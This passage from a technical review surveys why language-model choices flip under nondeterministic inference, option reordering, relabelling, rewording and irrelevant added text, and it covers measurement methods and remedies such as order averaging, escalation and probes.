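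**A fixed order of addition.** Batch-invariant kernels run more slowly on the GPU because the fastest order of addition depends on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The slowdown can also affect other users. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch, and total throughput fell by 56%.

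Newer methods are faster. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the standard kernels but process each new prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size while the model writes. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues use fixed values for settings that the software would otherwise adjust to the load. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels built for the model and reports minimal overhead. Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason to run evaluations on nondeterministic servers.

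Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens quickly, then recompute them in blocks of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to that point and continues from the recomputed token. Chu and colleagues' system, MarginGate, rechecks a token only when the logit gap is below a threshold. With a threshold of 4 logits, every test answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference. MarginGate rechecked 18.56% of tokens and took 29% longer than ordinary BF16, while rechecking every token took 65% longer.

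Most of that extra running time goes to making the last few answers match. A threshold of 0.5 logits made 97.5% of the answers match and added only 7% to the running time. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, full agreement required rechecking 49.5% of tokens. In the prototype, this took 85% longer than ordinary BF16, while rechecking every token took 72% longer.

**Training for wider gaps.** Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model itself. Training normally minimizes a loss that measures how badly the model predicts each token. They added a penalty for small gaps:

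loss = prediction loss + λ × max(0, m − gap)

Here, m is the desired gap and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero once the gap reaches m. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of rounding shift sizes, because rounding could lower the leading logit and raise the runner-up at the same time.

With this value of m, the share of GSM8K answers that diverged between a solo run and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller values of m reduced accuracy by as little as 1.3 points, although that difference was not statistically significant. The remaining flips happened at about the same gaps as before, with a median of 0.125 logits, because the training made near-ties rarer without reducing the rounding errors. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

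### A repeatable choice can still be arbitrary

Suppose the Aeris headphones lead the Voltic by 0.01 logits under one order of addition and trail by 0.01 under another. A server that always uses the first order will choose the Aeris in 1,000 runs out of 1,000. This consistency results from an engineering decision unrelated to the headphones, not from a firm preference. After a software update, the same server might choose the Voltic every time. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee of identical outputs does not cover changes in hardware, kernels or number format.

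Once a system is deterministic, repeating a run adds no information about how close the choice was. A choice is robust if it stays the same under changes that should not matter, so its logit gap must be large compared with the shifts those changes cause. Rounding often causes the smallest shifts. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's small model, 99.9% of the shifts in BF16 were below 0.375 logits. In Llama 3.1 70B, the bonus for the first-listed portfolio averaged a little under 0.6 logits. An option that leads by 0.5 logits might therefore stay ahead under almost any change in server load but lose when the options swap places.

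Training for wider gaps does not solve this problem either, because the penalty favours whichever token the model already ranks first, even if that token is wrong. The training can therefore make an arbitrary choice firmer.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that deterministic inference is harmful. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single greedy run shows only one of them. If a model would give a dangerous answer in 2% of sampled runs, a test with greedy decoding may never reveal it. They would rather keep the distribution and the meaning of the answers stable than make every run produce identical text.

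This is a good argument against relying on one greedy run, but not against deterministic servers, because SGLang's deterministic mode can also sample with a seed. A tester can run 100 seeds to see how the answers vary, then reproduce any run exactly.

Determinism also makes it easier to tell why a choice changes after a tester rewords a prompt. On an ordinary server, a different batch size may be responsible. A deterministic server rules that out, but the new wording may contain a different number of tokens, which can also change the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Rounding may explain the flip, regardless of what the new words mean, if the original gap was only 0.01 logits, but it is a very unlikely explanation if the gap was 3 logits.

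## Flips when options are reordered or relabelled

The usual way to measure how order affects a choice is a swap test. The tester shows the agent the same two options in both orders and records which one it picks each time.

### What a swap test shows

Three agents that use greedy decoding to buy headphones would give these results:

| How the agent chooses | Aeris clearly better | Aeris slightly better |
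|---|---|---|
| By content | Aeris in both orders | Aeris in both orders |
| By position | Whichever comes first | Whichever comes first |
| By position only when the products are close | Aeris in both orders | Whichever comes first |

An agent that always chooses by position and one that uses position only to break ties will both flip on close pairs when the options are reordered. To tell them apart, the test also needs pairs with a clear winner, where only the first agent still flips.

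Testing options in only one order can suggest the wrong explanation for a model's choice. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, told GPT-4o mini about a son who builds Lego castles from instructions and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, and asked which child was smarter. The model picked the son when he came first and the daughter when she did. Someone who had tried only one order might have reported gender bias.

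When the order of two options is shuffled, a model that chooses by position can appear to split its choices evenly between them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments on whether language models prefer text written by other language models. Across 27 runs, the models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, and order decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items.

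Flips can be common even when the average lean towards one slot is small, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, GPT-5.6-Terra scored only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means always taking the same slot, but swapping the options still changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs.

A swap test also needs a control that repeats requests with the order unchanged. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests JEV, a commercial model that returns a choice and its probability but no text, on pairs of political statements. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, JEV chose the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one set and 8.5% in another, so order caused most of the flips. JEV leaned towards the second statement in one set and showed almost no lean in the other.

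### Position, label or neither

When options are labelled A and B in order, moving an option from first to second place also changes its letter. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that reordering therefore cannot separate a preference for the first place from a preference for "A". To separate the two, the tester has to change the labels while keeping the options in place, or use labels with no natural order.

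*When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen model chose the best image from a small set. The images were labelled with arbitrary two-character codes instead of letters, but the model still picked the first one in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% if it had chosen evenly, so position was enough to produce the bias.

The favoured position can depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose the better of two summaries of a news article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, these figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the favoured position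 was the one next to the article.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games, including simplified forms of poker, then replayed the same deals with the list of legal moves reversed. On their measure of change, an agent that always takes the first listed move scores 1, and an agent that picks the same move wherever it appears scores 0. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.21, OLMo-2-13B 0.27 and Mistral-Nemo 0.19. They also compared runs that used different seeds but kept the normal order, which gave a noise floor of about 0.01 or less.

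When the list of moves was reversed, the models kept the same move at 71% to 87% of the decision points that Kingston and colleagues could classify, and the same list position at only 2% to 16%. In Liar's Dice, a bidding game with up to 12 legal moves, OLMo and Mistral instead usually chose a bid that matched neither their earlier bid nor its position. They did so at 76% and 90% of decision points respectively, although each figure rests on fewer than 40 points. Always choosing the bid in one position would not produce this pattern.

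An agent can also pass the test without weighing its options. In Leduc poker, Mistral kept its original move at all 177 decision points when its options were listed in reverse order. But in the main experiment, it had made the same move every time it had the same legal moves, whatever cards it held. An agent that always answers "call" will keep its move when the list is reordered, so the tester also has to change the cards.

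### Robust preferences, fragile preferences and indifference

Yin and colleagues asked whether order only breaks ties or can also override a real preference. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on résumés for four professions and on paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four quality tiers and compared similar ones within each tier. For example, GPT-4o-mini chose between Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue in the top colour tier and between Onyx and Obsidian in the bottom one.

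The table shows how often each model picked the first option at temperature 1, with tiers listed from best to worst. The last row is a later repeat of the colour test on Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Model | Résumés | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100%, 23%, 3%, 0% | 98%, 89%, 31%, 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63%, 11%, 1%, 0% | 73%, 15%, 20%, 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82%, 83%, 8%, 0% | 72%, 86%, 60%, 16% |
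| Claude 4 Sonnet | not tested | 91%, 16%, 4%, 2% |

All four models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, although they switched at different tiers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard from its training data, but this doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o-mini, at temperature zero, always picked the middle of three plain colours.

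Order also mattered more than gender. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured slot 93.6% of the time in same-gender pairs and 92.8% of the time in pairs of a man and a woman.

Yin and colleagues compare choices at two temperatures to distinguish cases where option order breaks a tie from cases where it overrides a preference. They present both orders equally often and count how often the model picks option *a* across both orders.

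| Preference for *a* over *b* | Share choosing *a* at temperature 0 | Share choosing *a* at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile | About 50% | Above 50% |
| None (indifference) | About 50% | 50% |

In one illustration of a fragile preference, option *a* is worth 5, option *b* is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature zero, the model always picks the first option (*a* by 5.2 to 5.1, or *b* by 5.3 to 5), so its choices alone look like indifference even though *b* is worth slightly more.

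Now suppose that temperature 1 adds random noise to the first option's value, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. When *a* is first, it wins unless the noise is below −0.1, so it wins 62.5% of the time. When *b* is first, it wins unless the noise is below −0.3, so it wins 87.5% of the time. Averaged over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals its small advantage.

In all 12 combinations of model and tier in the colour experiment, the models chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature zero. Yin and colleagues also ran 600 comparisons per combination at temperature 1 and found a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12. The largest was Llama 3 8B's preference for hot pink over burgundy, by 65% to 35%. Five of the eight remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests. With résumés, five of 12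 pairs showed a significant preference.

These results show that a model can have a preference even when order decides every choice at temperature zero. This is compatible with the view that order matters only near ties, since a fragile preference is a value gap smaller than the position bonus. The results don't show how common fragile preferences are, because Yin and colleagues deliberately chose colour pairs in which neither colour won consistently.

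### Newer models

The three main models in that study are old and small. The repeat on Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model from 2025, showed the same pattern across tiers, but the pattern appears untested on models released in 2026.

Order effects still occur, but their size varies widely between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates position bias in models that compare summaries. The bias was close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but strong for Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of the 908 cases the researchers counted as biased.

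*Tampered ML* (2026) reports order effects in more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to tell an original machine-learning research design from a copy with a planted flaw, and they often succeeded in one order but not the other. Even when they were right in both orders, several models, including GPT-5.5, reasoned longer and reported less confidence if the original came second.

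### Do order flips happen only near ties?

The portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied broadly fit the fixed-bonus account, in which a swap flips a choice only if the gap between the options is smaller than the bonus. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this account on judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. They showed 18 judges 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders and recorded each judge's confidence, the probability it gave for its own verdict.

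JEV fits the near-tie account well. Its verdict flipped on 46% of pairs when its confidence was below 0.6, but on only three of the 1,293 pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9. GPT-6 flipped on far fewer pairs and never at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Other judges often flipped while confident:

| Judge | Share of its flips made at a confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 0% (0 of 23) |
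| JEV | 3% (3 of 95) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70% |

This shows that a confident verdict may still depend on order, but it is weaker evidence that the options differed widely in value. Judges such as Gemini and Qwen stated their probabilities in their answers, and a judge that reports 95% confidence on almost every pair will make most of its flips at that level, including those on close pairs.

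Flips between the research designs in *Tampered ML* are harder to explain as near-ties. When a model chose the original design over the flawed one in only one order, another model checked the reasons it gave for that correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted flaw in 92% of these cases, so it could find a decisive difference between the designs, yet it chose the flawed one when the order changed. Order may have affected whether it noticed the flaw, which would change the value gap itself rather than add a small bonus to it.

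Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, looked inside four small open judge models for signs that a verdict would flip. They used 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark with a reference verdict for each pair. Swapping the order of the answers flipped 31% to 50% of verdicts, depending on the judge. In a control on 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping changed 19 to 47.

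In the original order, the judges agreed with the reference on 60% to 69% of stable pairs and 47% to 51% of flipping pairs. When a verdict flips, exactly one of the two answers is right, so accuracy on flipping pairs must average 50% over both orders. The result for stable pairs is more informative, since it shows that even stable verdicts were wrong 31% to 40% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, on the judge's activations (the numbers its network computes internally) from just before the verdict. They scored each probe by how often it gave a higher risk of flipping to a pair that flipped than to a stable one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and between 0.69 and 0.85 on a second benchmark without retraining.

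The logit gap between the two verdicts was a weaker predictor, scoring 0.74 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is hardly better than guessing. These judges write brief reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning may already have committed them to one answer. A wide gap at the last token is therefore poor evidence that the choice was never close. The probes show that activations contain information about flips, but they don't show that the judge uses it.

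Similarity between the options is also a weak predictor of flips. Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in flipping pairs were only negligibly more similar than those in stable pairs. But nearly all their pairs were close paraphrases, and summaries with similar wording can still differ in quality, for example if one gets a date wrong.

### Averaging both orders

The simplest remedy is to run both orders and combine the results. With a judge that reports probabilities, the averaged probability for answer A is

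P(A) = ½ [P(A wins when A is first) + P(A wins when B is first)]

If these two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and A wins, even though the judge's verdict flipped. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.5, which indicates no preference, although each verdict looked confident on its own.

Li and colleagues found that this raised JEV's accuracy only slightly, from 89.9% to 90.7%. It helped more with judges that were confident even when their verdicts flipped. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 82% to 91%.

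Averaging verdicts alone recovers less information about a model's preferences. If the verdict flips when the options are swapped, each option gets one win, and the average hides any fragile preference between them. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* counts these pairs as ties, which pulls a model's scores towards 50%. Testers who average verdicts should therefore also report how often they flip.

Scoring each answer separately does not avoid order effects, because the scoring instructions also have an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering the instructions changed the top-ranked answer on 21% to 38% of prompts, even for the least biased judge.

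### Sampling at a higher temperature

Yin and colleagues recommend running both orders many times at temperature 1, which can reveal a preference that greedy decoding hides. If the content favours A by *d* logits and the first slot adds *b*, A's average share is

½ [1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) + 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b)))]

This share is above 50% whenever *d* is positive, however large the bonus. But a large bonus makes the preference hard to detect. In the headphone example, where *d* is 0.2, *b* is 0.9 and the share is 54%, about 470 runs are typically enough to rule out an even split at the usual 95% level. If *b* is 4, A wins only 50.4% of the time, and the test needs about 5,500 runs. A tester who stops after 100 runs would probably call the model indifferent.

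The method also recovers only what the model prefers, which may not be the right answer.

### Allowing a tie

A judge model that cannot tell two answers apart could return a tie instead of choosing by position. Zarei and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries by allowing "Equal" as a third verdict. Without that option, swapping the order of the summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts.

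Adding the "Equal" option on its own increased disagreement between orders in six of eight settings, if a switch between "Equal" and a winner counts as a disagreement. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but in another 26.4% the model answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so offering the option changed its other choices.

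The "Equal" option worked better when the judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, such as fluency, and wrote an analysis first. Together, the analysis and the "Equal" option cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. Much of this stability came from judges answering "Equal" in both orders, which they did for 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 37% to 73% when they wrote the analysis but had no "Equal" option.

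A consistent tie is the right result if the judge is indifferent. If the judge has a fragile preference, the tie hides both that preference and the judge's rule for choosing by position. People who need a ranking should check both how many pairs flip and how many still have a winner.

### Escalating uncertain cases

Another approach is to accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Li and colleagues averaged JEV's probabilities over both orders and passed a pair to GPT-6 if the averaged confidence was below 0.9. This sent 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. The combined system was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

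Escalation recovers a better answer only if the first judge is unsure when it is wrong and the second judge is more reliable. The threshold also has to suit the task. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 on 96 pairs with GPT-5.6 as the second judge, and accuracy on JudgeBench was 4.8 points lower than with GPT-5.6 alone. With a judge such as Qwen3.5, a threshold on the confidence of a single verdict would miss most order flips, so the tester would have to run both orders first.

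Probes might show which pairs need a second run, although Shaik and colleagues did not measure how much work this would save. The probes require access to the model's activations, so they cannot be used on closed models.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for panels of judges that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. It combines the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between individual judges and the rest, and sensitivity to changes such as a swapped order. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority vote was wrong on 34% of all comparisons but on only 20% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The sensitivity part assumes that a swap shifts each judge's log-odds by the same amount on every pair. This part is therefore highest near ties by design, and it could miss a case like the research designs, where order may determine whether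 the judge notices a flaw.

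## Flips caused by rewording and irrelevant text

People often reword a prompt or change its layout without meaning to change the task. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the punctuation, spacing and capital letters around labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", trying ten layouts per task. The median difference between a model's best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points.

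Those models are old, and Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of the effect to scoring. Common methods look for an exact string or compare the probabilities of the option letters, so they can mark a right answer wrong if its form is unexpected. With this kind of scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each answer was right.

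However, individual answers can change even when average accuracy barely does. When human annotators checked the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. The figure was 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding distracting statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its average accuracy barely changed.

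### Rewording compared with rerunning

Some of these changes might have happened on a plain rerun. To compare the effects of rewording and rerunning, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, wrote seven equivalent versions of each question and had four models answer every version five times at temperature 0.7. Two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same version of a TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while answers to two different versions differed 17.2% of the time. Rewording caused more disagreement than rerunning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the model got only about 1% of questions right, so its answers rarely differed in correctness.

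A model can give the same answer on every rerun of a prompt and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick the top 20 genes from a borderline set. Given two similar prompts, some models produced nearly the same list for both, while others produced almost entirely different lists, even when each prompt gave a stable list on reruns. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have had some reason to answer them differently.

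### Meaningless words before a question

It is hard to prove that a paraphrase keeps exactly the same meaning. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, avoided this problem by leaving each question unchanged and placing about 10,000 tokens of random strings, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before it. The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the random strings and 20 times with them, at temperature 1. Six models used no reasoning, and the other two, whose reasoning cannot be turned off, used their lowest setting.

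For each question i, the change in accuracy is

Δᵢ = share correct with added text − share correct without it

Zhang and colleagues then define two measures:

instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = −(average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the largest drops)

Suppose nonsense text raises a model's accuracy on one question from 50% to 80% and lowers it on another from 90% to 60%. The average change is zero, but the instability is 30 points. Worst-tail degradation measures only the largest drops in accuracy.

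Both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. A model that gets a question right half the time might score 12 out of 20 in one batch and 9 out of 20 in the next. Chance alone produces an average difference of about 13 percentage points on such a question. To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues drew both batches at random from the answers given without the nonsense text, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. They then subtracted the noise floor from the measured value. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 4.6 points and the noise floor was 2.2, which leaves 2.4.

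This correction is approximate. Chance inflates the absolute change most when the true change is near zero, so subtracting the full noise floor removes too much where the text has a large effect. As a check, the researchers used half of the runs to pick the worst 10% of questions and the other half to measure the drop. The drop exceeded the corrected figure in 31 of 32 model-benchmark combinations, so the corrected figures are probably somewhat low.

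The table shows corrected results on GPQA, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (low reasoning) | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (minimal reasoning) | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Average accuracy changed by less than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that used no reasoning. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drops on three of the four benchmarks, while the nonsense often helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, and the 10% that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

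One question GPT-5.4 did worse on with the nonsense was "Compute 22 / 2 + 9". The model opened with the wrong option, 19, either way. Without the nonsense, it then calculated 11 + 9 = 20 and corrected itself, but with the nonsense it wrote 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer. The nonsense helped on a question about the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss. GPT-5.4 wrongly included overheads in the price without the nonsense, but left them out with it.

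These effects were repeatable within a model but did not carry over to others. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in the two halves of a model's runs correlated at 0.73 on average, while the changes in different models correlated at 0.00 on average. A tester therefore can't use one model to find the questions that are fragile for another.

### Longer texts and other kinds of text

Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. Testing with short additions would therefore be a poor way to predict which decisions an agent might change late in a long task.

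Agents rarely read random letters, but their prompts accumulate old web pages and earlier tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested random web pages and a history of unrelated questions and answers. Both changed GPT-5.4's answers, and the question-and-answer history caused the most instability, perhaps because it looked most like the task.

Training that makes a model more accurate can also make it less stable. In tests with 1,000 tokens of nonsense, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B was 20 points more accurate on MMLU than the base version, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base version.

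### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering made the models much more stable in this experiment. With low reasoning effort instead of none, GPT-5.4 scored much lower on both measures and nearly matched GPT-5.5. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation in either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes misread a question or applied the wrong rule. Step-by-step thinking helped GPT-4.1 less on SimpleQA, where worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6 points. SimpleQA tests factual recall, and a model that has recalled a wrong fact, such as the wrong football team, cannot easily correct it by reasoning.

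Reasoning can reduce stability under rewording. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the built-in thinking mode of several Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU questions in their original wording fell by 3 points, but the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Buchanan and Foster also found that explanations often increased position bias. These results suggest that testers should measure the effect of reasoning for each model and type of perturbation.

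### Uncertainty predicts how far an answer moves, but not which way

If flips happen mainly near ties, adding nonsense text should have the largest effect on questions where the model was already unsure. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on 1,690 questions. They measured the model's prior uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy on a question without the nonsense text. This value is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

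Measuring uncertainty and change from the same runs would exaggerate the link between them. If a model that is nearly always right happens to make unusually many errors in the runs without the nonsense text, it will look uncertain, and its return to normal in the runs with the text will look like an effect of the text. Zhang and colleagues therefore used separate runs for the two measurements. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the change.

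A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the rankings. But with so few runs per question, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. The true correlation may therefore be closer to 0.5, which would account for about a quarter of the variation.

Some correlation between uncertainty and change in probability is expected, because a given shift in logits changes probabilities near 50% the most. But the correlation was still 0.21 when the researchers measured changes in log-odds, which removes this effect. In simulations where every question received the same log-odds shift, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. Uncertain answers therefore moved further than a uniform shift would predict.

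This is the closest the experiment comes to testing near-ties, but its questions have right answers, while many of an agent's choices do not. It also measures uncertainty about being right, which differs from how close the options are. A model that wavers between two wrong answers has an uncertainty of zero on this measure, although its choice could easily flip.

### Other evidence on near-ties

Three other studies measured confidence in the chosen option more directly. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked small models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. They measured the margin m, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin with the passage was close to a linear function of the margin without it:

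m(with text) ≈ a × m(without text) + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object was in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so the new margin was 0.55 times the original minus 1.05. A "yes" becomes a "no" if its original margin is below −b/a, or about 1.9. For example, a margin of 1 falls to −0.5 and the answer flips, while a margin of 3 falls only to 0.6. Flips were most common at small margins across the models and benchmarks.

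Here, the irrelevant text pushed answers in one direction, so the earlier formula for rewording would not apply, because it assumes that shifts average zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among the parts of its input, so extra text takes attention away from the image and also pushes the answer in a particular direction. Reduced attention to the image shrinks the margin, and the push from the text can reverse it.

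The effect was often stronger when the prompt introduced the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image". On one benchmark, this introduction raised the flip rate of Qwen2-VL-7B from 4.3% to 42%. But it misrepresents the task, so these flips are weaker evidence of instability.

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, had models classify rows of data, for example by predicting whether someone would donate blood. They rewrote each row as a list, as sentences or in other formats, and also reordered the columns. About a third of each model's decisions changed under at least one of six rewrites. The table shows how well confidence predicted these changes.

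| Model | How the researchers measured confidence | Share of all rows that changed | Share of the most confident quarter that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | Probability from the model | 33.8% | 0.9% |
| Kev-27B | Probability from the model | 32.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Agreement among ten answers | 31.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Confidence the model stated | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Agreement among ten answers | 35.5% | 26.8% |

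The first three rows fit the near-tie account very well. The measure of confidence also matters, since the same Qwen3.8-27B decisions look far less predictable when the tester relies on the model's stated confidence. Llama 3.3 70B often changed its answer even when its ten answers agreed.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to the near-tie account. Rewording made 38.1% of right answers wrong when the model's confidence was low, but still did so for 18.5% when it was high. One reason may be that the researchers measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in the written solution, so a model could score as confident while being unsure at the one step that decides the answer.

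Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. Only language models checked them, and the types of rewording include "content removal" and "added ambiguity". The most damaging type, which made 48.9% of right answers wrong, turned a problem into a series of smaller questions. The printed example is about the total thickness of four books, but the visible part of the new version gives no thicknesses. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which seems reasonable.

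### Rewording a choice with no right answer

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) reworded a choice that depends on preferences. Everyone in a group picks A or B. People who pick A survive, and people who pick B die if fewer than half the group picks B. One version of the prompt begins with a promise that anyone who picks A will survive. The other emphasizes that everyone will survive if more than half pick B.

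Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 trials with the first version and 39 of 40 with the second. GPT models went from 2 of 99 to 67 of 100, and Grok models from 14 of 40 to 21 of 40. Each model answered each version only five times, which is too few to show much about individual models, but the overall shift is too large to be chance.

This shift was probably not small. The models sampled at temperature 0.3, where even a modest logit gap produces a nearly consistent choice. But if all the Claude models had the same gap, moving from 3 in 40 to 39 in 40 would still take a shift of about 1.8 logits, about three times the bonus for the first-listed portfolio in Llama 3.1 70B.

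Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, and their outcomes are the same except at an exact tie, which the second version does not cover. But the better choice depends on what other people do. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same prompt could reasonably expect more people to choose B after reading that B can save everyone. The reversal was therefore not necessarily irrational. The experiment also did not measure how close the two options were in value.

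### How a choice settles during reasoning

In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b changed its favoured move six times on average. In decisions where the text clearly announced the final move, the favoured move had stopped changing a median of 523 tokens before the announcement. Even after the eventual move had reached a probability above 0.9, the favoured move changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

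Reasoning also made the model's moves more consistent with its values. Okcu and colleagues estimated from the model's activations where it "believed" it was in the maze, and from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated the belief-action gap:

belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

In the worked example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. In the experiment, the average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning. This measure is rough, because in a held-out test the estimated values correctly predicted only 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning.

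To test how easily a decision could change while the model was still reasoning, the researchers stopped the reasoning partway and added a sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct. They then made the model choose immediately. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the model's original move.

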